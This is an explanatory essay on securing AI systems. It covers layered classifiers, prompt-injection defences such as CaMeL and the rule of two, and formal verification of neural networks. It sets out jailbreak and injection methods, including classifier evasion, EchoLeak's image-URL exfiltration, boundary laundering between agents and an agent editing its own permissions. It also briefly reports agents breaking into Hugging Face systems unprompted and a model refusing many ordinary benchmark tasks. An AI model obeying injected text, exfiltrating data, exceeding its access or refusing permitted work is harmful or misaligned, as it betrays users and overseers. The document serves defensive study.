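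How much protection extra layers add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose three barriers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, the proportion of attacks that get past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If every input that defeats one barrier also defeats the others, the three together still miss 10 per cent, the same as one barrier alone.

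Real barriers probably fall in between, and even a small overlap in what they miss makes them much less effective together. If 5 per cent of attacks use a disguise that none of the three barriers can recognise, and each barrier independently misses 5.3 per cent of the rest, each still misses about 10 per cent in total. Testing them one at a time would therefore give the same result as before. But together they now miss slightly more than 5 per cent, about fifty times the figure for independent barriers. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time.

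Layers built from similar models are likely to have such overlaps. Developers often start with language models of the same family, which learned from much the same text, and then train them on the same examples of attacks. If those examples don't include a particular way of disguising an attack, every layer may miss it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a related problem with weaker monitors. A capable model and an attacker may be able to communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret, so upgrading the main model without upgrading its monitors can make the system easier to attack.

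The 2025 classifiers had another kind of overlap, because the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier only the answer. Red-teamers got harmful exchanges past both by making the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. Two such attacks also made the model less capable, lowering its score on a test of advanced science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. But the loss varied, and an attacker might find a method that weakens the model less. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request.

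They also added a different type of detector, a probe that scores the guarded model's internal activity. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teaming, two classifiers built from language models ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and a classifier did. Combining the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is direct evidence that detectors of different types work better together, but the team chose the best weighting for each pair on the same attacks it used to compare them. The test also relied on saved attacks, and nobody in it was trying to beat the probe and the classifier at once.

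### Ten thousand false alarms

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a million inputs include 100 attacks, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It catches 99 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If the system blocks every flagged input, it rejects thousands of harmless inputs to stop 99 attacks. If it sends them all to human reviewers, the reviewers will soon expect every alarm to be false.

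Designers can use the low-compute detector to sort inputs and have a better one decide which to block. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it confirms 98 of the 99 attacks and wrongly blocks about 100 innocent inputs, so about half of its alarms are real. In practice the result will be worse, because innocent inputs that trigger one detector, such as a student's question about how nerve agents work, are likely to trigger the other.

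Cunningham and colleagues built their final system in this way. The probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. The team ran it for a month as a "shadow deployment" on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real conversations without interfering with them. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent. In a million inputs, the classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. Even if 100 of the million were attacks and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

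Another remedy is to judge accounts as well as single messages. If each harmless message has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an innocent user who sends ten messages has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of triggering three or more alarms. This calculation again assumes that false alarms are independent, but a chemistry teacher who writes only about chemistry is more likely to trigger several.

A false alarm also does less harm if the response to it is mild. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers that can block a request. When they do, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. PromptGuard, by contrast, discarded every document it flagged, which left its agent unable to finish most tasks.

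Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 system. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
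| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds much less computing than before, roughly 1 per cent for Opus 4 by Anthropic's figures. The company also says the refusal rate is 87 per cent lower than before, but that compares 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 points measured in the original study. The rate is about a third lower than that of the rebuilt 2025 system in the table.

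The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. If the system were as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 such flaws on average, but would reveal one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The four tests also differed in the models guarded and in some of the questions and rewards. The results depend on who does the testing, too. The paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the design with two exchange classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

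### Repair after release

Developers who expect some attacks to succeed need to detect them quickly and respond. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such case, which arose within days of the model's release on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got past the classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. The US government learned of this and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for all users.

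The company then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls this a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

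Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them should reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the Amazon technique did not get beyond it.

The episode is mixed evidence for relying on layers. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness in less than three weeks and did not have to withdraw the model for good. But another company found the weakness, and because there was no account check, a narrow bypass led to a complete shutdown.

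Anthropic has since proposed that developers grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. It has also announced a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Developers also search for weaknesses themselves. Forkast reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated jailbreak discovery for GPT-5.6 and promised to continue red-teaming after release.

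### Whether delay is enough

The obvious objection is that persistent attackers still get through. AISI reports finding a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks. Defenders of layers mostly concede this, but claim that layers make attacks take enough time and resources for somebody to notice them and for people outside the company to prepare.

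AISI's measurements support the claim about time. An expert testing two leading systems for biological misuse needed 10 minutes to break the older one and over 7 hours to break the other, released six months later. AISI attributes such improvements to added layers and faster repair. It found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so better models do not seem to be automatically harder to break.

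The cost in money varies even more. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their tools would cost over $14,000. They warn that these figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Even $14,000 is a small sum for a government or a criminal gang. An attacker can also switch to the least protected model that is good enough for the purpose, or download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and run it without the outer layers.

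Delay can still be valuable if people use the time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can use it. Governments and companies can strengthen other protections during this period. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also conclude that prevention alone is not enough. Their statement of research priorities, which had contributors from 13 countries, makes society's ability to withstand failures and misuse a separate research area.

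How much protection the layers give depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected in 2025 that Anthropic's challenge counted only universal jailbreaks, although a method that answered just some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues have a partial answer. Their best red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If an amateur has a 60 per cent chance of getting a full answer at each step of a ten-step process, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or 0.6 per cent. But an expert who already knows nine steps has a 60 per cent chance of getting the missing one.

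The mail assistant poses the same problem as that missing step. An attacker who wants a medical letter from the mailbox needs only one email to work. The company may detect the attack within minutes and block it everywhere within days, which protects its other users, but it cannot get the letter back.

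## The view that the model must be treated as untrusted and limited from outside

A leaked letter cannot be recovered, so some security researchers want ordinary software outside the model to check each email before it is sent, whatever the model has read. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for this in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. They compare the agent with an operating system, which runs programs by thousands of authors without assuming that any program will behave well. A game on a phone cannot read the banking app's files, even if the game's developer is dishonest, because the operating system blocks the request. They argue that an agent's security should likewise not depend on its model behaving well.

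They also point to the poor record of defences built into the model. Researchers broke one defence after another for image classifiers, and attackers keep getting past those inside language models. The team thinks this hasn't become much harder, which is doubtful for the best current systems, since AISI found that its expert needed hours rather than minutes to break a newer one. But the argument only requires that some attacks get through, and some still do.

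Limits enforced from outside the model also apply no matter what causes a bad action. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker was directing them, so a defence that only looked for attackers would have missed the cause.

### Five principles from older systems

The central component is the reference monitor, which sits outside the model, checks every requested action against a policy, and allows or blocks it. In the mail assistant, it could be a fairly short piece of ordinary code between the model and the mail server. The model can submit a request to send a file to an address, but only the monitor can send it. The owner, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and nothing in an email can make it more permissive.

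The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. For the mail assistant, the base also includes the policy and the operating system. Engineers try to keep this base small because any mistake in it may let an attacker in. Christodorescu and colleagues exclude the model from it. They also advise against using a second language model as the monitor, because an attacker may be able to fool it too and nobody can state precisely what it will allow.

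The team sets out five principles, all of them older than language models. The examples apply them to the mail assistant.

| Principle | What it would mean for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Least privilege: a component gets only the permissions its task needs | While summarising the morning's email, it can read today's messages but cannot send or delete anything |
| Tamper resistance: attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | Neither the model nor an incoming email can add a name to the list of permitted recipients |
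| Complete mediation: the monitor checks every request, with no way round it | The check covers calendar invitations and images loaded from the web as well as emails, because all of them can carry data out |
| Secure information flow: sensitive data does not reach places that may not have it | It may read a medical letter and may write to a colleague, but may not put the letter's contents in that message |
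| The human weak link: designers allow for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | It asks for approval rarely, and shows the real recipient and attachment when it does |

If developers remove a permission from a policy of this kind and the monitor works, everything the policy already ruled out stays ruled out. Training offers no such assurance. He and colleagues found that agents trained on more attacks sometimes became easier to hijack. However, the policy's guarantee is only as good as the policy itself, and turning an owner's wishes into rules that software can enforce is hard.

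### Instructions and data in one stream

Conventional computers once had a similar weakness, in which attackers sent data to a program and the machine ran it as code. Processors now let the operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Databases have a comparable protection, in which a program sends the command and the customer's text separately, so words typed into a name field cannot become part of the command.

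A language model has no equivalent, because the developer's rules, the owner's request and the stranger's email all reach it as one stream of tokens. The software can mark the email as data, but how the model interprets the marker depends on its training. Christodorescu and colleagues conjecture that persistent attackers will always get around a separation that exists only inside the model. They have no proof, but their proposal doesn't need one, because the remaining protections apply even when the model has confused data with instructions.

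A complete separation would also interfere with ordinary work. An agent using an unfamiliar program needs to read the manual and follow its instructions. Web browsers do something similar when they load code from other sites and restrict what it can access. But a browser can usually identify which site the code came from, while an agent often cannot tell where an instruction originated.

### How CaMeL handles a malicious email

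In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working design in 2025 and called it CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. A capability here is a label attached to a piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that the label records where the data came from and who may read it. CaMeL works in five steps:

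1. A planning model receives the owner's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that says which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the tools. It stores each result under a name and attaches the label.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a date, and the planning model never reads it.
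4. If the program computes a new value from old ones, the new value takes on their labels.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check on the tool, the values going into it and their labels. The check returns "allow" or "deny".

Labelling data and enforcing where it may go is called information flow control. To see why CaMeL needs it as well as the two models, suppose the owner of the mail assistant writes, "Send the signed lease to the address in my landlord's latest email." The planning model might produce this program, simplified here:

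```
letter  = latest_email("landlord")
address = ask_reader("Where should the lease go?", letter)
lease   = find_file("signed lease")
send_email(address, lease)
```

A stranger posing as the landlord sent the latest email. It contains hidden instructions to forward the owner's last ten messages to the stranger and to give the stranger's address as the landlord's.

The forwarding fails because the quarantined model, which reads the instruction, has no tool for sending anything. The program also has no step that forwards messages, because the planning model wrote it before the assistant opened the email.

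The other instruction gets further. The quarantined model returns the stranger's address, the interpreter stores it, and the program continues to its last line as planned. Splitting the agent into two models does not prevent this, since the attacker has changed a value without changing the plan. The labels stop the lease from being sent to that address. The lease's label names two permitted readers, the owner and the landlord at his saved address. The stranger's address is not one of them, so the policy check denies the request, and the assistant can save a draft and wait for the owner. The check would also deny a request to send the lease to the real landlord if he had changed his address.

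### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the benchmark's tasks with the security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. This loss of seven percentage points is small given that the design stops a whole class of attack.

The loss in completed tasks can be much larger. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policy checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only half as many tasks as with the checks off. They were promoting a rival design, and banking is probably an unfavourable case, because an agent that pays a bill often has to take the recipient's details from a document somebody else wrote. But many office tasks have the same structure. CaMeL is also slow. In tests reported in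 *ToolFence* (2026), it took significantly longer than defences that only filter or reword the text, partly because the planning model has to write a whole program.

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL. The first was in how the interpreter labels secret data. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is below some limit. If the balance is above it, the program skips the change and the interpreter does not mark the variable as secret, but anyone who sees that the variable is unchanged learns something about the balance. The second gap was in the software around the interpreter, which tried again after a failure. Each attempt reveals one yes-or-no fact about the secret data, through whether the policy blocks it, so an attacker could recover the whole secret with enough attempts. Both mistakes are in the trusted computing base, which the approach relies on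 to be correct.

Their own agent labels every value, including in cases like these, and its interpreter has machine-checked proofs. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. So at least some of the lost usefulness may come from CaMeL's particular design and policies.

### The rule of two

Many companies that connect a model to their mail system will not build a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives them a simpler test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties within one session:

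- it processes input that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule builds on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the data and send it out. Meta's version widens the third item from communicating to changing anything, so it also covers an agent that deletes files.

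The mail assistant has all three properties, so its developers have to remove one. They could let it read messages only from trusted senders, deny it access to the real mailbox, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. An agent's permissions may also change during a session. For instance, the agent could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens any internal system.

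The rule is easy to apply, and the decision no longer depends on the model's judgement. Its weak point is the word "trusted", because the stranger who writes from an old address still in the owner's contacts would pass as a trusted sender.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but noticed a further problem. Meta's diagram had marked every pair of properties as safe, but an agent that reads hostile input and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to private data. For example, an agent that edits a public encyclopedia could delete articles because a web page told it to. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without that property should only be able to affect things like an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower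 risk". Under Ayzenberg's reading, the rule covers Willison's case, but developers have to decide which systems matter before they can count an agent's properties.

### EchoLeak and eleven other attacks

In June 2025, the company Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. The company called it EchoLeak. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search retrieved both the attacker's email and confidential material. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive of that material into the web address of an image. The employee's software automatically requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

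Anything Copilot had retrieved for the employee could have leaked this way. Microsoft had defences, including a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a list of approved sites for images. Aim's researchers worded the email so the classifier missed it, and sent the image request through one of Microsoft's own approved services.

Copilot's design left out several of the five principles. Copilot could read everything the employee could, whatever the question. Mediation was incomplete because the image check covered the address but not the data inside it, and the approved service offered a way around the check. No label kept confidential material out of an outgoing request once a stranger's email had influenced the answer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no customer had been affected.

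A different Copilot flaw from 2024 worked in much the same way, except that the user had to click a link. It is one of eleven published attacks on agents that Christodorescu and colleagues sorted by the principles each attack violated. By their count, all eleven involved a failure of secure information flow, six broke least privilege, three got past incomplete mediation, two exploited tampering, and two exploited human error. In one of the tampering cases, the coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, so an injected instruction could give the agent permission to run the attacker's commands.

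The pattern is a good argument for controlling where data goes, although the evidence has limits. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one co-author, Johann Rehberger, who looks for this kind of flaw. The team worked out afterwards which principles would have helped, but did not rebuild the products to test them. They also concede that, in several cases, nobody yet knows how to apply the principle fully. For example, Copilot's developers cannot list every safe web address.

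### What the monitor cannot block

A reference monitor controls actions, so it cannot stop an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, as in Chen and colleagues' medical test. CaMeL does not solve this problem, because hostile text can still mislead its quarantined model. If the owner asks what the landlord wants, a hostile email can make the summary she reads false. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that leave the user's task unchanged but supply it with false data. CaMeL without policies only cut the attacks' success rate from 49.1 to 25.0 per cent, while a strict set of policies that the team had extended cut it to zero.

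CaMeL has a different difficulty with tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads. If a user writes "Do what my manager asks in her latest email", the planning model can plan almost nothing, because it is not allowed to read the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the uncompleted tasks in its tests to this problem. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only take steps that are already in its program.

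The planning model can write a program with alternatives, such as "if the meeting has moved, cancel the taxi". This makes the agent more flexible, but it also lets anyone who can send a convincing email about the meeting cancel the taxi. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They do not count it as a breach, because the attacker can only choose between actions that the plan already allowed. An owner who still needed the taxi might disagree.

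Labels can also spread until they are useless. If a language model reads a public web page, a private calendar and a stranger's email and then writes one sentence, nobody can currently work out which source each word depends on, so the safe assumption is that the sentence carries the labels of all three. After a few such steps, nearly all the data in the system is labelled both secret and untrusted, and a strict policy blocks nearly everything. Designers therefore allow exceptions, in which someone authorises the release of a particular secret or accepts a particular piece of outside data for a stated purpose.

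The person who approves an action is often the user, and this is the weakest part of the arrangement. An assistant that asks for approval 30 times a day asks about 11,000 times a year, and an attacker needs the user to carelessly approve only one harmful request. Meta lists blind confirmation as one way an agent that follows its rule can still fail. People also turn off the approval requests. One of the eleven attacks, on the code editor Cursor, worked only if the developer had disabled the approval step. Another targeted the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out. The attack used a command that Claude Code's developers had mistakenly exempted.

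### When agents give each other instructions

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one coordinating and others handling mail, databases or files. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system is not secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

The researchers built a system of three agents and asked the coordinator to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. A database agent fetched the records. In one of them, the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator changed its plan, because in both of them the interpreter kept the records away from the planning model. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request,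 so its planning model took the planted instruction as a legitimate order and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

The team calls this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to the next. They also prove, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, that any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this problem if even one tool can return untrusted data.

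The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into two parts. One is a plain instruction, such as "send this person the attached text", which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other carries the data and its labels, and the planning model never reads the data. The interpreter blocks any message whose instruction part depends on something a tool returned.

To test this, they adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinator and two to four specialised agents shared each set of tasks. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each of five models, and measured how many of 97 tasks the agents completed without an attack. They switched off CaMeL's policy checks, so the results show only the effect of keeping untrusted data away from the planning models. The three figures in each cell are for no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent, and multi-CaMeL.

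| Model | Attacked tasks in which the attack succeeded (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 |

With CaMeL in each agent, about nine of 4,745 attack attempts succeeded, all using boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those as well. Nine is a small number, but the explanation is convincing because the team could trace the planted text through the programs the agents wrote.

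Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra performance loss from multi-CaMeL, compared with ordinary CaMeL, as modest. That fits their other test, the industrial maintenance tasks in AssetOpsBench, where the extra loss averaged 3.2 percentage points. It fits the table less well, since the extra loss there averages almost 9 points. The total loss is severe for the older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, completed about a third as many tasks under multi-CaMeL as it did without protection. The losses are smaller for the two strongest models. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the other 45 it completed 91.1 per cent without CaMeL and 84.4 per cent with either version.

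No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without protection, so on this test, users who added multi-CaMeL would lose nearly a quarter of the tasks the model could otherwise complete and gain no measurable security. The team warns that this result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that red-teamers who adapt their attacks have beaten every leading model in a large public competition. The case for using multi-CaMeL with such a model therefore depends on attacks the benchmark does not include.

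The proof and the remedy also apply only to hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single superior. When agents write to each other as equals or leave notes in a shared file, it is not obvious where software could separate instructions from data.

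## The view that safe behaviour should be proved mathematically

Garby and colleagues found two ways in which CaMeL could leak secrets. Further testing could not show that there are no others, because each test tries only one input and an attacker needs only one that the testers missed. A mathematical proof could show this, at least for the part of the system it covers, because it applies to every input of a stated kind.

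Even a very large number of tests covers few of the possible inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier certification methods for aircraft collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. For a neural network with five inputs, that is enough to try about 17 values of each input in every combination, because 17^5 is about 1.4 million. The tests would miss a dangerous answer that occurs only between those values. If the encounters were random and all the tests passed, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about two in a million similar encounters would go wrong. That is reassuring about ordinary flights but not about attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick encounters at random.

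A proof that rules out a wrong answer within certain limits also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within those limits. Adversarial training gives no such assurance, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had no proof, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

### Carrying a range of inputs through a network

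A small example shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a network helps to keep a car in its lane. Its input x is the car's drift from the middle of the lane, negative to the left and positive to the right, and its output y is how hard to steer back. The network has two neurons, and y is the sum of their outputs. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other does the same with −x. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5 when x is between −1 and 2.

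1. The first neuron receives a value between −1 and 2, so it passes on a value between 0 and 2.
2. The second neuron receives a value between −2 and 1, so it passes on a value between 0 and 1.
3. The sum is therefore between 0 and 3.

This is not yet a proof, because 3 is more than 2.5. The calculation overestimates y because it allows both neurons to reach their maximum at once, which no single x can cause. Splitting the range fixes this. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 2, the second neuron gives 0 and the first at most 2, so y is at most 2. Both limits are below 2.5, which completes the proof. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample, such as x = 2.

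Verification programs work in much the same way and end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed. The main difficulty is time, because each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. The best programs avoid most of the splitting into cases by tracking how each neuron's value depends on the input, instead of recording only its lowest and highest values.

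### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

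Katz and colleagues wrote a verification program, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties of these networks.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
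| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
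| The advice is consistent in a particular region (three versions) | 1 for each version | Proved for all |

In total, the checks produced 130 proofs and 36 refutations, and five gave no answer. Checking the property in the first row alone took about four and a half days of computing.

The refutations had different causes. For the weak left turn, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row were acceptable because the engineers had written a rule that the system did not need to follow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away.

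All ten properties concern the advice, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed and checked regularly that the rounding errors stayed small, but they concede that these checks do not strictly guarantee the results.

### What verification programs could handle in 2026

Researchers have held an annual competition for these programs since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. With a limit of about two minutes per problem, three of the 13 programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems.

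The programs can now handle some fairly large networks. The winner proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Each claim was that certain small changes to a particular photograph would not alter the network's answer, and some allowed changes to only a single pixel.

Size isn't the only obstacle. Another set of 45 problems used much smaller networks that read German road signs. No program proved any of the claims about them, and the winning program refuted 36. Nearly all the weights in these networks are +1 or −1, which is unusual, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who wants a proof about a driverless car's vision.

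It is also difficult to prove claims about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One set of problems used transformers with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. They classified about 60 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The winner proved 123 of 200 claims about them. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the designers of the problems had removed pictures with known counterexamples, so the problems are a poor test of whether a program falsely reports proofs. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 100,000 times larger than these transformers.

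Networks that are easy to verify have also so far tended to be less accurate. The competition included two classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 per colour value. The better one had 57.19 per cent ordinary accuracy, and the verification program proved its answers correct and robust for 35.49 per cent of the test pictures. The leading RobustBench entry is far more accurate on unaltered pictures and gets about twice as many right under attacks of the same size, though without any proof. Slow verification explains little of the difference, since the program ran out of time on only 1.34 per cent of the pictures.

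Verification programs can have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner had one such error, and Agate, an unfinished program, had 955. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had written it over two months. A clean record in a competition is weak evidence that a program has no bugs, whoever wrote it. The organisers hope eventually to require every program to output a proof that a separate program can check. A buggy verifier would then do less damage, because the checker should reject its faulty proofs.

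### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the size limit because it doesn't analyse the neurons. It turns any image classifier into a "smoothed" one. To label a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. The original classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier gives the most common label.

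Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the picture can alter this answer if it is shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, where colour values run from 0 to 1.

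Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because adding noise to a picture and to a slightly altered version of it produces largely the same kind of images, so the classifier can't label the two groups very differently. In this example, a change of length 0.32 can lower the share of the most common label from 90 per cent to 74 per cent at worst. The share can fall to 50 per cent, where the second most common label may equal it, only when the change reaches 0.64.

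An attacker with a budget of 0.64 could change one colour value by 163 steps out of 255, or 100 values by 16 steps each. If the attacker spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values in a typical 224-by-224-pixel photograph, each value could change by less than half a step. The attacks on RobustBench's small pictures are allowed to change every value by up to 8 steps. A strip of tape on a road sign could easily exceed 0.64, because it changes many pixels a lot.

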